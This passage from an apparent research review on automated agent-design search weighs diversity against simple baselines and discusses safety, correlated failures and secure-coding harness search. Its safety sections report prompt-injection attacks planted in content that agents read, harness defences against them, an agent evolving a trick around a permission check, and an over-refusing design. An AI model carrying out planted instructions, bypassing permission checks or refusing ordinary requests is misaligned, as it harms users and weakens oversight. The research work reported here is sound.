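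The evidence covers mathematical tasks with exact scores. Pelleriti and colleagues don't explain how they picked the 15 programs for the comparison with final results. Tuning would also be harder for agents, because much of an agent's design is prompt text with no numbers to adjust, and 24 tests could require thousands of agent runs.

### Simple methods that match elaborate ones

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares established search systems with two methods that never select parents by score. *Independent sampling* uses a language model to generate many programs from scratch and returns the best. *Sequential sampling* has the model write a batch of programs, then prompts it for the next batch with a few randomly chosen ones that ran without errors. In the mathematical tests, sequential sampling used batches of 20 and restarted from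 scratch after ten batches.

The table shows how often each simple method did at least as well as the established system.

| Tasks | Established system | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical bounds | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Machine-learning competitions | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Combinatorial optimisation | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

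Within each set of tasks, every system had the same budget: $20 per mathematical problem, 24 hours per competition and 50 programs per optimisation problem. The mathematical comparison used only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so the exact counts could easily change. Even so, the elaborate systems showed no consistent advantage.

In the mathematical tests, the choice of search space mattered more than the choice of search method. On one problem, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods improved the previous bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues let the programs use a wider class of functions, ShinkaEvolve and the simple methods all reached 0.3482, a gain about 20 times as large. For agent design, this suggests that giving the search a new tool or a new kind of control flow may improve results more than preserving variety among the designs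 it can already write.

Gideoni and colleagues also tested agent design, using agents built on GPT-4.1 nano to answer questions from AIME, an American mathematics contest. Meta Agent Search, ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling each chose an agent by its results on 30 questions, asked three times each. All three agents scored more than ten percentage points lower on a contest from a new year, where they also did worse than a simple majority vote over several answers.

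Part of the drop came from harder questions, but the majority vote lost only about five points. Much of the rest came from luck in the original scores. When Gideoni and colleagues repeated the tests ten times, the agent from ShinkaEvolve had a 49% chance of beating the one from independent sampling, so the two were practically equal.

They then retested the best agents from independent sampling on more questions before choosing one. The agent chosen this way beat every agent chosen without retesting and did about as well as a majority vote over ten answers. In this test, more reliable scores helped more than a more sophisticated search method. Keeping more agents may help little if the scores don't distinguish good agents from lucky ones.

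These results count against complicated search systems, including their mechanisms for preserving diversity, but they don't show that convergence is harmless. Independent samples can't converge on an early winner, because no program influences the next. Sequential sampling restarts regularly and ignores scores when it picks examples, both classical ways to preserve variety. Gideoni and colleagues suggest that ShinkaEvolve may have lost on the optimisation problems because its step-by-step search committed to poor paths, or because it wasted attempts on small patches where the simple methods wrote whole programs.

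### A proof that separate cells can help

Keeping different kinds of candidates provably helps a search for one best answer on some problems. *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (Qian, Xue and Wang, 2024) compares MAP-Elites with a plain evolutionary algorithm of the same population size, which replaces its worst member whenever a new candidate scores higher.

A small version of their first example shows the difference. A transport network has four hubs and six depots, with one road between each hub and each depot, for a total of 24 roads. A planner has four cameras, each of which watches every road that ends at its location. Cameras at the four hubs cover all 24 roads, while cameras at four depots cover only 16. Moving the cameras from depots to hubs one at a time changes the total as follows.

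| Cameras at hubs | Cameras at depots | Roads covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 16 |
| 1 | 3 | 15 |
| 2 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 1 | 19 |
| 4 | 0 | 24 |

The first move makes things worse, and the second only restores the old total. A population full of depot arrangements can therefore get stuck. MAP-Elites avoids this if its descriptor is the number of cameras, because it also keeps the best arrangement with one, two and three cameras. A single camera covers six roads at a hub and four at a depot, so the one-camera cell ends up holding a hub. Adding one hub at a time then produces arrangements that cover 12, 18 and 24 roads.

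The general proof works in the same way. Let k be the number of items the search may choose, and suppose that extra items bring diminishing returns. From any selection with fewer than k items, some single addition closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best possible score. After k such additions, the score is at least

1 − (1 − 1/k)^k ≥ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%

of the best possible. With n items to choose from, MAP-Elites gets there in an expected time of order n²(log n + k). On large versions of the network, the plain algorithm's expected time to do much better than half of the optimum grows exponentially. Qian and colleagues prove a similar contrast for finding the cheapest collection of sets that covers everything.

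The assumptions differ greatly from the conditions of agent design. Mutation flips each yes-or-no choice independently with probability 1/n, and scores are exact. The descriptor also fits the problem perfectly, because good solutions can be built by adding one item at a time. The proof follows the steps of a standard greedy method that always adds the most useful item, and that method has the same guarantee without an archive.

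The exponential time is also an average. In the proof, the chance of getting trapped shrinks exponentially as the problem grows, but escaping takes so long that the few trapped runs determine the average. The theorem would still hold if most runs of the plain algorithm did well, and restarts might remove much of the plain algorithm's disadvantage. The theorem shows that cells can provide stepping stones, but not how often a real search needs them.

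### Splitting the objective

A search can also keep stepping stones without any measure of diversity. In *Objectives Are All You Need*, Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023) divide one score into many smaller ones and pick parents by lexicase selection. This method orders the smaller scores randomly, keeps only the candidates that do best on the first, then only the best of those on the second, and so on. It uses a new order for every parent, so a specialist can be selected when the scores it does best on come early.

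In the earlier example, only prompt R solved the fifth of the five tasks. Lexicase selection picks R when that task comes first in the random order, which happens 20% of the time, and picks P otherwise. GEPA's rule gives the same probabilities.

Boldi and colleagues tested lexicase selection on two deceptive problems, with ten runs each and the same number of evaluations as MAP-Elites. In the knight's tour, a chess knight must visit all 64 squares exactly once, and a tour that misses one square may look nothing like a complete one. They counted visited squares separately in 4, 16 or 64 regions of the board. With 16 or 64 regions, lexicase selection found longer tours than MAP-Elites, which used the knight's final square as its descriptor. In a maze with misleading dead ends, lexicase selection reached the goal sooner than MAP-Elites when the score had several parts, but failed with a single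 score.

The population stayed varied because different candidates were best at different things, so this result supports diversity but weakens the case for descriptors. Agent searches could use the idea with little extra work, because they already score every task separately. GEPA's advantage over a search that always edits its best prompt fits this explanation. However, the method behind this result explored less well than MAP-Elites when the aim was to reach every part of a maze efficiently and the smaller scores covered periods of time instead of places.

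### When diversity should pay

Differences in the problem, the proposer, the budget and the goal explain some of the conflict between results. The table separates tested claims from inferences.

| Condition | Diversity should pay when | Tested | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | small improvements lead away from the best design, or are rare | in mazes, chess tours and machine-learning research tasks | that many agent-design problems are like this |
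| Proposer | it can refine unusual designs but seldom makes several needed changes at once | that novelty without refinement is unproductive | that stronger proposers need fewer stepping stones |
| Budget | the search can afford to refine several families | no direct test | the whole condition |
| Goal | people want a set of different designs | in mazes and robotics | the value of such a set for agents |

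The evidence on deception in agent design is still indirect. Archives helped self-improving coding agents, but the comparisons usually removed selection or the whole population along with the old designs, so they don't isolate the effect of keeping those designs. After a search, researchers can look for signs of deception by checking whether the best agent's ancestors scored below their own parents, provided they retest the agents often enough to rule out luck.

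A stronger proposer could reduce the need for diversity by making all the changes an improvement requires in one proposal. In the earlier example, a coding agent had to write its own tests and also use the results, and only about one proposal in 400 made both changes. If a stronger model made each change independently in one proposal out of three, one in nine would contain both, and the search would hardly need to keep designs with only one of them. But a capable model with fixed habits may never propose one of the changes, and an archive of earlier proposals wouldn't supply it.

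How the budget affects the value of diversity depends on how soon refinement stops producing improvements. If a family of agents needs about 50 tests to reach its potential, a search with 200 tests can develop four families. A search with only 50 tests could give each of four families about 12, and probably none of them would improve much. Small agent searches may therefore do better to sample several independent ideas first and then refine one or two. Sakarvadia and colleagues found that starting with independent attempts improved three established systems, but they didn't vary the number of families.

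If people want several different designs, diversity is itself a goal of the search. *Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2020) gives the example of robots that can walk in every direction. A company might want a cheap agent for routine requests and a slower one for difficult cases, and a search that returns 50 versions of the slower agent would leave it without the cheap one. Almost all the experiments here that count against diversity judged a search by its best score, so finding a second useful design did not improve the result.

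## Whether narrow search misses safer designs

A search that keeps only variants of one idea may leave people without a safer design to choose. This concern rests on four premises:

1. Equally useful designs differ in how safe they are.
2. Some of the safer ones are within reach of a search.
3. A search guided only by task scores drops them or never writes them.
4. A more diverse search would find them.

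The first two have good support, the third has some, and the fourth has very little. Studies also use "safety" to mean different things, for example refusing harmful requests, ignoring instructions an attacker has planted in an email, or writing code without security holes. A design that does well on one may do badly on another.

### Equally useful designs with different safety

*Evolution Under Fire* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example. It compares defences on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which agents shop, manage code projects and handle daily errands while reading outside content. In the attacked version of each task, some of that content contains an instruction from an attacker. Two simple harnesses for GPT-4o-mini completed the same number of tasks, 25 of 60 without attacks and 211 of 560 with them. The attacker succeeded in 32% of attacked cases against the harness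 that repeated the user's request after every tool response, and in 47% against the one that marked tool output as untrusted.

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, ran a much larger test of whether the harness matters. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, answered questions from four benchmarks. These covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with the user's opinion) and whether a model refuses the right requests. Each model answered directly and through three harnesses, which gave 60,112 scored answers in total. The table shows the average change in safety compared with direct answers.

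| Harness | What it does | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | alternates reasoning with calls to simple tools | −0.8 |
| Multi-agent | a second copy of the model criticises the answer, and the first may revise it | −0.8 |
| Map-reduce | splits the question into parts, answers them separately and combines the results | −7.3 |

The 95% interval for map-reduce runs from −8.1 to −6.4, so this harness produces roughly one extra bad answer in every 14. The other two effects are within the two-point margin that Gringras had decided in advance to treat as negligible.

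The choice of harness explains only 0.5% of the variation in results, against 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. Harnesses can still matter, because when every answer counts as either safe or unsafe, even a seven-point drop in one of four setups can't explain much more than 0.5%. The averages also hide large effects in opposite directions. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered the score of Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8. A harness that is safer with one base model may therefore be less safe with another.

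Some of the map-reduce effect comes from the question format. Most questions were multiple choice, and the harness usually dropped the answer options when it split a question into parts. Simply asking the same questions with or without options changed the scores by about 5 to 20 points, partly because the two formats need different scoring methods. Gringras also didn't match the harnesses for usefulness, so map-reduce may just be a worse way to answer short questions.

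The study supports testing every combination of model and harness. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) makes the related argument that a model's answers to safety questions may not predict what an agent built on it will do, because agents differ from bare models in their inputs, outputs, interactions and internal processing.

### Searches that found safer designs

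*AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) searched for safer designs directly. It scored each agent on capability, using one of three benchmarks, and on safety, using a language model to judge the agent's answers to harmful requests. The search began with the same seven hand-written agents as Meta Agent Search, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ten new ones in each of 20 generations. The search grouped agents by an embedding of their names and code. Within each group, it drew parents from the Pareto frontier, the designs that no other design in the group beats on one objective without doing worse on the other.

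A widely cited 79.4% improvement in safety comes from the three runs. The table shows the design that Rosser and Foerster chose from each run for its combined scores. Among the starting agents, the safest scored 40.8 on safety and the most helpful scored 87.2 on helpfulness. Rosser and Foerster measured helpfulness with the question set TruthfulQA.

| Capability benchmark | Best starting agent's capability | Chosen design's capability | Safety | Helpfulness |
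|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 78.0 | 62.0 | 86.0 | 83.6 |
| MMLU | 81.6 | 84.0 | 84.4 | 76.0 |
| GPQA | 32.4 | 36.8 | 49.2 | 86.8 |

The 79.4% is the average relative gain over the score of 40.8, or 32 percentage points. On DROP, the safe design lost 16 points of capability compared with the best starting agent, and on MMLU it lost about 11 points of helpfulness. The third design, on GPQA, kept both capability and helpfulness but gained only eight points of safety.

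A less famous design from the DROP run is better evidence that an agent can be made safer without becoming less capable or helpful. It scored 79.0 on capability, 46.4 on safety and 88.0 on helpfulness. The most capable starting agent scored 78.0, 25.8 and 87.2, so the new design scored about 20 points higher on safety and slightly higher on the other two measures.

The search also produced a design that scored 95.2 on safety, largely by refusing to answer, while its helpfulness fell to 49.6. Rosser and Foerster excluded designs like this from their chosen results, which they could do only because they had measured helpfulness separately.

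The safety scores may be less reliable than their error margins of about six points suggest. A second experiment used the same test but gave points for unsafe answers instead of safe ones. One starting agent, which assigns roles to copies of the model, had scored 18.0 for safety in the first experiment, the lowest of the seven. In the second, it scored 46.4 for harm, equivalent to a safety score of 53.6, the highest of the seven. The other starting agents' scores changed by less than eight points. If 53.6 were the right baseline, the largest gain would be 60% instead of 111%.

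Wang and colleagues found a larger improvement, and their result relies less on a language model's judgement because AgentDyn checks whether the attacker's goal was carried out. Their best harness reduced successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini from 50.4% to 3.0% and raised the share of tasks completed under attack from 36.1% to 39.1%. When users legitimately asked for the same operations, it completed 25 of 28 requests, down from all 28. The same attacked cases guided the search and produced the final score, so part of the gain could be overfitting. However, the harness also reduced successful attacks on a different base model, Qwen3.5-35B, from 32.1% to 0.9%.

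Results were weaker on a second benchmark that covers a broader range of unsafe behaviour. There the search reduced the unsafe share of responses from 82.6% to 62.0%, but helpfulness fell from 54.8% to 48.3%. Current searches can find safer harnesses, though sometimes with a loss of helpfulness.

### What a search for task scores leaves behind

The usual argument for the third premise is that safety measures take time and effort, so a search that rewards only results will remove them. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, give the example of a coding agent that finds a way around a permission check. If the agent stores the trick as a reusable skill and gets a high task score, later versions inherit it. A scorer that doesn't detect the violation will keep favouring them.

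*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that small losses compound. If each generation loses 1% of its compliance with safety rules, about 40% is gone after 50 generations, since 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61. This calculation assumes that every generation gets worse, but the experiments with a fixed base model show a less regular pattern.

When Rosser and Foerster ran their search for capability alone, safety rose slightly. They conclude that ignoring safety doesn't strongly push a search toward safer or less safe designs. Even in the run that rewarded unsafe answers, the design with the best DROP score answered unsafely in 26% of cases, compared with 74% for a starting agent with practically the same DROP score. This experiment didn't measure helpfulness, so the new design may have been refusing too often.

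Task scores may also reward habits that happen to be good for safety. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, Xu (2026) let models rewrite the harness they were running on, starting from 49 lines of code. The models added independent reviews of the work and checks that a task was complete, though nobody had asked for either. Xu didn't measure safety, so we don't know whether these additions made the agents safer.

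The best test of what a search misses comes from secure coding. Yu and colleagues used two benchmarks that run the code an agent writes. In SecRepoBench, the agent fills in missing code in existing C and C++ projects, and in BaxBench it writes the server side of web applications. A solution is functional if it passes the tests and secure if it blocks a prepared attack that the agent never sees.

They compared their own method with Meta-Harness, whose proposer is a coding agent. One version of Meta-Harness received feedback on function only, and another on both function and security. The table gives averages over three runs.

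| Tasks | Function: function-only / both | Security: before search | Security: function-only | Security: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecRepoBench, used in the search | 73.3 / 70.0 | 56.7 | 60.0 | 73.3 |
| SecRepoBench, new tasks | 73.3 / 73.3 | 66.7 | 60.0 | 70.0 |
| SecRepoBench, new kinds of fault | 70.0 / 70.0 | 46.7 | 43.3 | 50.0 |
| BaxBench, used in the search | 71.4 / 71.4 | 50.0 | 53.6 | 64.3 |
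| BaxBench, new tasks | 64.3 / 62.4 | 50.0 | 53.6 | 57.1 |
| BaxBench, least similar tasks | 60.7 / 60.7 | 46.4 | 39.3 | 50.0 |

When the search optimized for function alone, the code's security rose on three of the six sets of tasks and fell on the other three, including both sets that differed most from the search tasks. But the search missed safer harnesses that worked about as well. With feedback on both function and security, security was higher on all six sets, by 3.5 to 13.3 points, while function was equal on four and at most 3.3 points lower on the other two. Each set had only about 30 tasks, so a ten-point gap is about three tasks, though the security gain was consistent across sets.

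These results don't show whether the function-only search produced secure harnesses and then dropped them, or never produced any. An archive would help with dropped harnesses, but not if the proposer never wrote secure ones because it was never shown a security failure. To find out which happened, researchers would have to test the rejected harnesses for security as well.

A test by Wang and colleagues suggests that feedback influences what the proposer writes. After a first round of search, they used a language model to write new attacks against the best harnesses and kept those that succeeded without spoiling the user's task. Two searches then continued from the same point for 128 more proposals each, one with evidence from the new attacks and one without. They produced 37 and 38 sufficiently useful harnesses. The search with the new evidence found four harnesses against which attacks succeeded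 in at most 32 of the 560 cases, and the other search found one. The new attacks also influenced which parents the search picked, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from better proposals.

Safety declines more when self-improvement changes the model's weights. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) reports that the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by about 25 percentage points across three model families over 500 steps of training without safety constraints. This is weak evidence about harness search, which keeps the weights fixed.

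Agents that store experience are a closer case. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) compares how often attacks on an agent succeed before and after it builds up a memory of past tasks, with the base model held fixed. Such comparisons need careful controls. *SEABench* (2026) criticises earlier work for showing that evolved agents are less safe overall without showing that self-evolution caused their failures, rather than chance or something else.

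### Searching for function and security together

Harmony Harness, the method that Yu and colleagues propose, keeps several harnesses that suit different preferences between function and security. Each preference is a pair of weights, λ₁ for function and λ₂ for security, that add up to 1. Let z₁ and z₂ be the best scores found so far on each objective, by any harness. The search gives a harness H with scores f₁ and f₂ the penalty

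g(H) = max( λ₁·(z₁ − f₁), λ₂·(z₂ − f₂) ),

and for each preference it keeps the harness with the lowest penalty.

Suppose the best scores so far are 0.80 on both objectives. Harness P scores 0.80 on function and 0.54 on security, and harness Q scores 0.65 on both. With equal weights, P has a penalty of 0.13 and Q has one of 0.075, so the search keeps Q. With weights of 0.9 for function and 0.1 for security, P has a penalty of 0.026 and Q has one of 0.135, so the search keeps P as well.

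A weighted sum with equal weights would instead rank P first, with an average of 0.67. If a third harness scored 0.54 on function and 0.80 on security, no choice of weights would rank Q first, although Q has the highest minimum score of the three.

The search improves the harnesses as follows:

1. Take the harness stored for one preference. If it has stalled, start from a neighbouring preference's harness instead.
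2. Have a language model read its failures, with the emphasis that the weights require, and suggest a cause.
3. Edit the tools, the stored skills or the control logic. The edit goes either into a part meant for all coding tasks or into one for the current benchmark.
4. Check that the new harness still runs, and test it on both objectives.
5. Let it replace the stored harnesses of at most two similar preferences, wherever its penalty is lower.

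After the search, the method picks the harness whose lower score is highest. When that harness runs, a planner chooses which of its parts to use for each task.

The table compares ways of using the two objectives on the 30 SecRepoBench tasks that guided the search. The last column counts tasks where the same solution was both functional and secure.

| Search | Function | Security | Both on the same task |
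|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7 | 56.7 | 46.7 |
| Function only | 73.3 | 60.0 | 56.7 |
| Security only | 70.0 | 66.7 | 46.7 |
| Alternating between the two | 70.0 | 76.7 | 70.0 |
| Weighted sum | 70.0 | 73.3 | 70.0 |
| Security as a minimum requirement | 70.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Harmony Harness | 76.7 | 93.3 | 76.7 |

Evolving for security alone produced no additional solutions that were both functional and secure. Requiring a minimum level of security helped little, because the search doesn't reward further security improvements once a harness meets the requirement.

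The first rows aren't fully comparable with the last. The function-only scores are identical to those of Meta-Harness, which lacks the planner and the division into general and benchmark-specific parts. Without these components, Harmony Harness solved 63.3% of the tasks both functionally and securely, compared with 76.7% for the full method. The security-only row is also uncertain, because another table in the paper seems to give the same result with the function and security scores swapped.

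Function and security often improved together, which weakens the case for diversity more than any other finding. Yu and colleagues ran only the part of their method that keeps several preferences, for three generations and 15 new harnesses. After the first two generations, the frontier contained two harnesses, one with 70.0 on both objectives and one with 56.7 on function and 76.7 on security. In the third generation, one harness scored 70.0 on function and 76.7 on security. It matched or beat every other harness on both, so a varied population had no measured trade-off left to preserve.

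The trade-off remained in some cases. On new tasks, two harnesses from the same run each led on one objective, by only 3.3 points. A BaxBench run also ended with two harnesses that each led on one objective. Yu and colleagues expect larger conflicts in other settings, for example when a security fix breaks old tests. Asking permission before risky actions might also conflict with an agent's speed more than making code secure conflicts with making it work.

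Another result shows why a winner should be chosen using new tasks. One harness was evolved for its score on the search tasks, without feedback from running the code and the attacks. It solved 35.0% of held-out tasks both functionally and securely, while the harness it started from solved 43.3%. This is overfitting, and a more varied population would not necessarily have prevented it. The result also doesn't show that security fell, because the paper gives only the combined score for the evolved harness.

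### Variety is no substitute for measurement

Suppose one in ten families of equally useful designs is much safer than the rest. A search that keeps one family has a 10% chance of including a safer one, and a search that keeps ten independent families has a chance of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. But if people then choose by task score alone, the chance that they deploy a safer design is 10% either way. Keeping more families raises that chance only if people also test the designs for safety.

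Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, show this with real search software. Their programs decide whether an agent may carry out a protected action. A typical way to make them more efficient is to store an earlier permission and check again only when the user's token changes. This is safe until the service allows people to delegate permissions. Someone can then withdraw the original permission without changing the token, and the program will keep acting on it.

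The researchers introduced such a change partway through 48 searches built from parts of OpenEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine. When the searches kept using their old scores, 22 of the 48 ended by selecting an unsafe program, even though each of those 22 had a fully correct one in its archive. When the researchers retested the stored programs under the new rules and let the search continue for the same number of edits, all 48 ended with a correct program. On separate tests that combined events in new ways, three of these programs were unsafe, compared with 25 of those selected under the old scores.

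Those 22 searches already had the safe program, so a lack of variety wasn't the problem. The archive made recovery quick because the search could switch to a stored program before writing any new code. But in another test, a rule change made every stored program invalid, and the only safe response was to stop until the search produced a new one.

Keeping one old design that is known to be safe can provide much of this benefit without a diverse population. Zhang and colleagues took 42 programs that had become unsafe and gave the proposer either the failed program or the correct original as the starting point for repairs. After six generations, 14 programs were still unsafe when repairs started from the failed program, compared with one when they started from the original.

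The same study shows that self-improvement can be made safe without losing most of its benefit. In 288 matched runs, either fully testing every selected program or returning to an earlier program that passed the current tests gave fully correct final results. The programs still cut the cost of serving requests by more than 43% on average, excluding the cost of the tests.

A large archive combined with a safety score can also fail to produce security gains that carry over to new kinds of fault. Yu and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps every working agent, with function and security merged into one score. On SecRepoBench, security rose by 20 points on the search tasks but not at all on new kinds of fault. Meta-Harness, given feedback on both objectives, gained 16.6 points on the search tasks and 3.3 on new kinds of fault. The two systems differ in too many ways to attribute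 the difference in results to the archive.

### Whether diversity itself has been tested

No study here isolates diversity as the cause of safer designs. Wang and colleagues came closest by comparing three ways to pick parents. All three searches started from the same harness, produced 128 new ones and measured safety and usefulness. A harness could become a parent only if it kept at least 80% of the original's successes on each measure of usefulness.

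| Choice of parent | Lowest rate of successful attacks | Harnesses useful enough to be parents |
|---|---|---|
| From the Pareto frontier | 9.3% | 33 |
| At random from all useful harnesses | 19.1% | 45 |
| Always from one line of descent | 28.0% | 63 |

Both searches that could return to older branches did better than the single line, whose last harness had drifted back up to 44.1%. This supports keeping alternatives. But random choice, which gave every useful harness the same chance, did worse than the frontier search, so giving more designs a chance was not enough. The frontier search chooses from more designs than the single line and selects more strongly for safety than random choice, and the comparison can't separate these effects.

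The result also seems to rest on one search per method. Wang and colleagues didn't measure how different the harnesses were, so the frontier rule might have kept many versions of one defence. Since safer harnesses were allowed to lose up to a fifth of their successes, some of the difference in attacks could reflect a difference in usefulness.

The other studies leave the question open for different reasons. Rosser and Foerster grouped their agents by similarity both when searching for capability alone and when searching for capability and safety, so their comparison tests the effect of the safety score, not of the grouping. Yu and colleagues changed how the search combined its objectives, which parts of the harness it edited and whether a planner was present, but they didn't compare a varied population with a uniform one under the same safety score. They also found that code distance was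 barely related to differences in scores, which suggests that preserving differences in code would be a poor way to find safer harnesses.

A direct test would use four searches with the same proposer, starting designs and budget. Two would score only task success, one with a mechanism that protects variety, such as MAP-Elites, and one without. The other two would be the same but add a safety score. After all four had finished, the researchers would test every design for safety, including the rejected ones, and compare the safest designs at equal levels of usefulness. If the varied search without a safety score produced safer designs than the narrow one, diversity would have helped on its own. If the two searches with a safety score produced equally safe designs, measuring safety would have been enough without protecting variety.

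The final choice would need fresh tests, because the design that looks safest, like the one with the top task score, may only have been lucky in earlier tests. Choosing from a larger archive makes this overestimate of safety bigger, so a varied search needs more safety testing as well as more designs.

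## Why agents that share parts fail together

A company may run thousands of copies of the design it chooses, and other companies may run different designs on the same base model. The more strongly these agents' failures are correlated, the more likely it is that many will fail at once. All designs from one search share a base model because the search holds the model fixed. If the search converges, they also share most of their harness. The risk that convergence adds therefore depends on how much of the correlation comes from the harness rather than the model.

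### The arithmetic

Suppose two agents each fail a randomly chosen task with probability p, and let r be the correlation between their failures. It is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if the agents always fail together. Both fail with probability

P(both fail) = p² + r·p(1 − p).

If two agents each fail on 5% of tasks and their failures are independent, both fail on 0.25% of tasks. If their failures have a correlation of 0.5, both fail on 2.6%, about ten times as often. A second agent that takes over when the first one fails would succeed in 95% of those cases if failures are independent, but in fewer than half if the correlation is 0.5.

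Correlation leaves the average number of failures unchanged but bunches them together. For n agents with the same correlation between every pair, the share that fails on a given task has the variance

p(1 − p)·[r + (1 − r)/n].

Adding agents shrinks only the part of the variance that is divided by n, so the variance never falls below r·p(1 − p). With 100 independent agents, the share that fails has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. If r is 0.5, the standard deviation is about 15 points, and using 10,000 agents would barely reduce it.

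The same limit applies to votes. If the errors of n voters have an average correlation of r, they average out only as well as those of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent voters, which is never more than 1/r. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives such a ceiling for panels of language models that judge answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine model judges had an average error correlation of 0.39, which made them worth 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation would not raise this above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one item in the whole test.

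The correlation between pairs of agents does not determine how often all the agents fail together. Suppose 100 agents each fail 5% of tasks, and the correlation r between each pair's failures is 0.5. If they all succeed or fail together on half of the tasks and behave independently on the rest, all 100 fail on 2.5% of tasks. If the chance of failure instead varies smoothly from task to task, following a beta distribution, all 100 fail on only about 0.06%. Assessing the risk of total failure therefore requires the full table of results, not just r.

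### Correlation without shared parts

Agents with nothing in common can still fail together because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose 10% of tasks are hard, and two unrelated agents each fail half of the hard tasks and none of the easy ones. Each agent then fails 5% of all tasks. If their failures on hard tasks are independent, both agents fail a quarter of the hard tasks, or 2.5% of all tasks. Across all tasks, the correlation between their failures is 0.47.

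Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, states the general rule, which goes back to work by Eckhardt and Lee on software reliability. If a(x) and b(x) are the two agents' chances of failing on task x, then on average

P(both fail) = E[a]·E[b] + Cov(a, b).

The covariance is positive if the same tasks are hard for both agents. It can be negative if each agent is strong where the other is weak, and such a pair fails together less often than independent agents would.

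Attributing a high correlation to a shared model or harness therefore requires comparing agents that share that part with agents that do not, on the same tasks.

### Twenty-seven programmers, then 48 programs by agents

The classic experiment on this question is John Knight and Nancy Leveson's 1986 test of N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program independently and a majority vote decides each output. They had 27 programmers at two universities each write a program, from the same specification, that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests before it ran on a million random inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. A later analysis traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in geometric calculations.

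*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with five agent harnesses, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the first 200 tests, and 27 of those never failed on the million inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected by chance. One program with 10,469 failures accounts for most of the expected overlaps, so the pooled comparison understates how much shared failures exceed chance. Among programs in the same language, shared failures were 17 to 155 times as common as expected.

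Most of the overlap came from one mistake. Two of the program's 15 conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points. For a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains the points, so the program wrongly determines that they don't fit.

Voting helped, but far less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. Ron and colleagues tested majority voting in every possible trio of the 48 programs. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a trio failed on 131. With independent failures, trios would have failed on about 0.3. Eighteen programs failed on between 100 and 1,000 inputs each. If all 18 had failed on the same 419 inputs, trios would have averaged 131 failures, as observed. Voting removed isolated mistakes, including those of the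 worst program, but it could not remove the circle mistake when at least two programs in a trio made it.

Using a different harness did little to prevent shared failures. Among pairs of faulty programs from different harnesses, 87 of 158 (55%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 34 of 52 pairs (65%) from the same harness. But each model ran in only one harness, so this small difference could come from either the model or the harness. The experiment also covers only one specification, parts of which are ambiguous.

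The study by Nogueira and colleagues, the source of the shared-failure score Z for measuring diversity, is broader, covering 12 models, 224 contest problems, five languages and three prompt styles. Z is the correlation r multiplied by √(T − 1), where T is the number of tests. With ten ordinary tests per problem, the average Z of 2.04 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7 between faulty programs. Pairs written by the same model scored 0.36 higher in Z than pairs written by different models, a difference of only about 0.12 in r. Prompt style made almost no difference (0.03 in Z, or 0.01 in r).

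Most of the correlation remained when the models differed, and some of it must reflect tests that are hard for any program. The extra correlation within one model was still large enough to affect voting. Groups of three or five programs achieved about 44% of the improvement in reliability that independent failures would have allowed, while groups from a single model achieved less than 30%.

### When models choose the same wrong answer

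How often two models agree is a poor measure of shared error, because accurate models often agree simply because both are right. The cosine similarity between agents' results has the same bias.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, avoid this by looking only at questions that both models got wrong and counting how often they chose the same wrong answer. They used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions:

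- On HuggingFace, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, pairs of models agreed on 42% of their shared errors. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 13%.
- On Helm, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they agreed on 60%, against 33% for random choice.

The researchers also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, using 1,800 résumé-job pairs. People rated 450 of these pairs, and the models' differences from the human ratings were also strongly correlated.

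Kim and colleagues then used a regression to find which shared features go with more agreement. The table gives the increase in percentage points.

| Feature of the pair | HuggingFace | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| Same base architecture | 7.6 | no data |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 | 13.5 |

On Helm, the models' accuracy mattered much more than which company made them, but this was not the case on HuggingFace. Shared origins may be more visible on HuggingFace because it covers open models, many of them variants of one another. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company has publicly described a connection.

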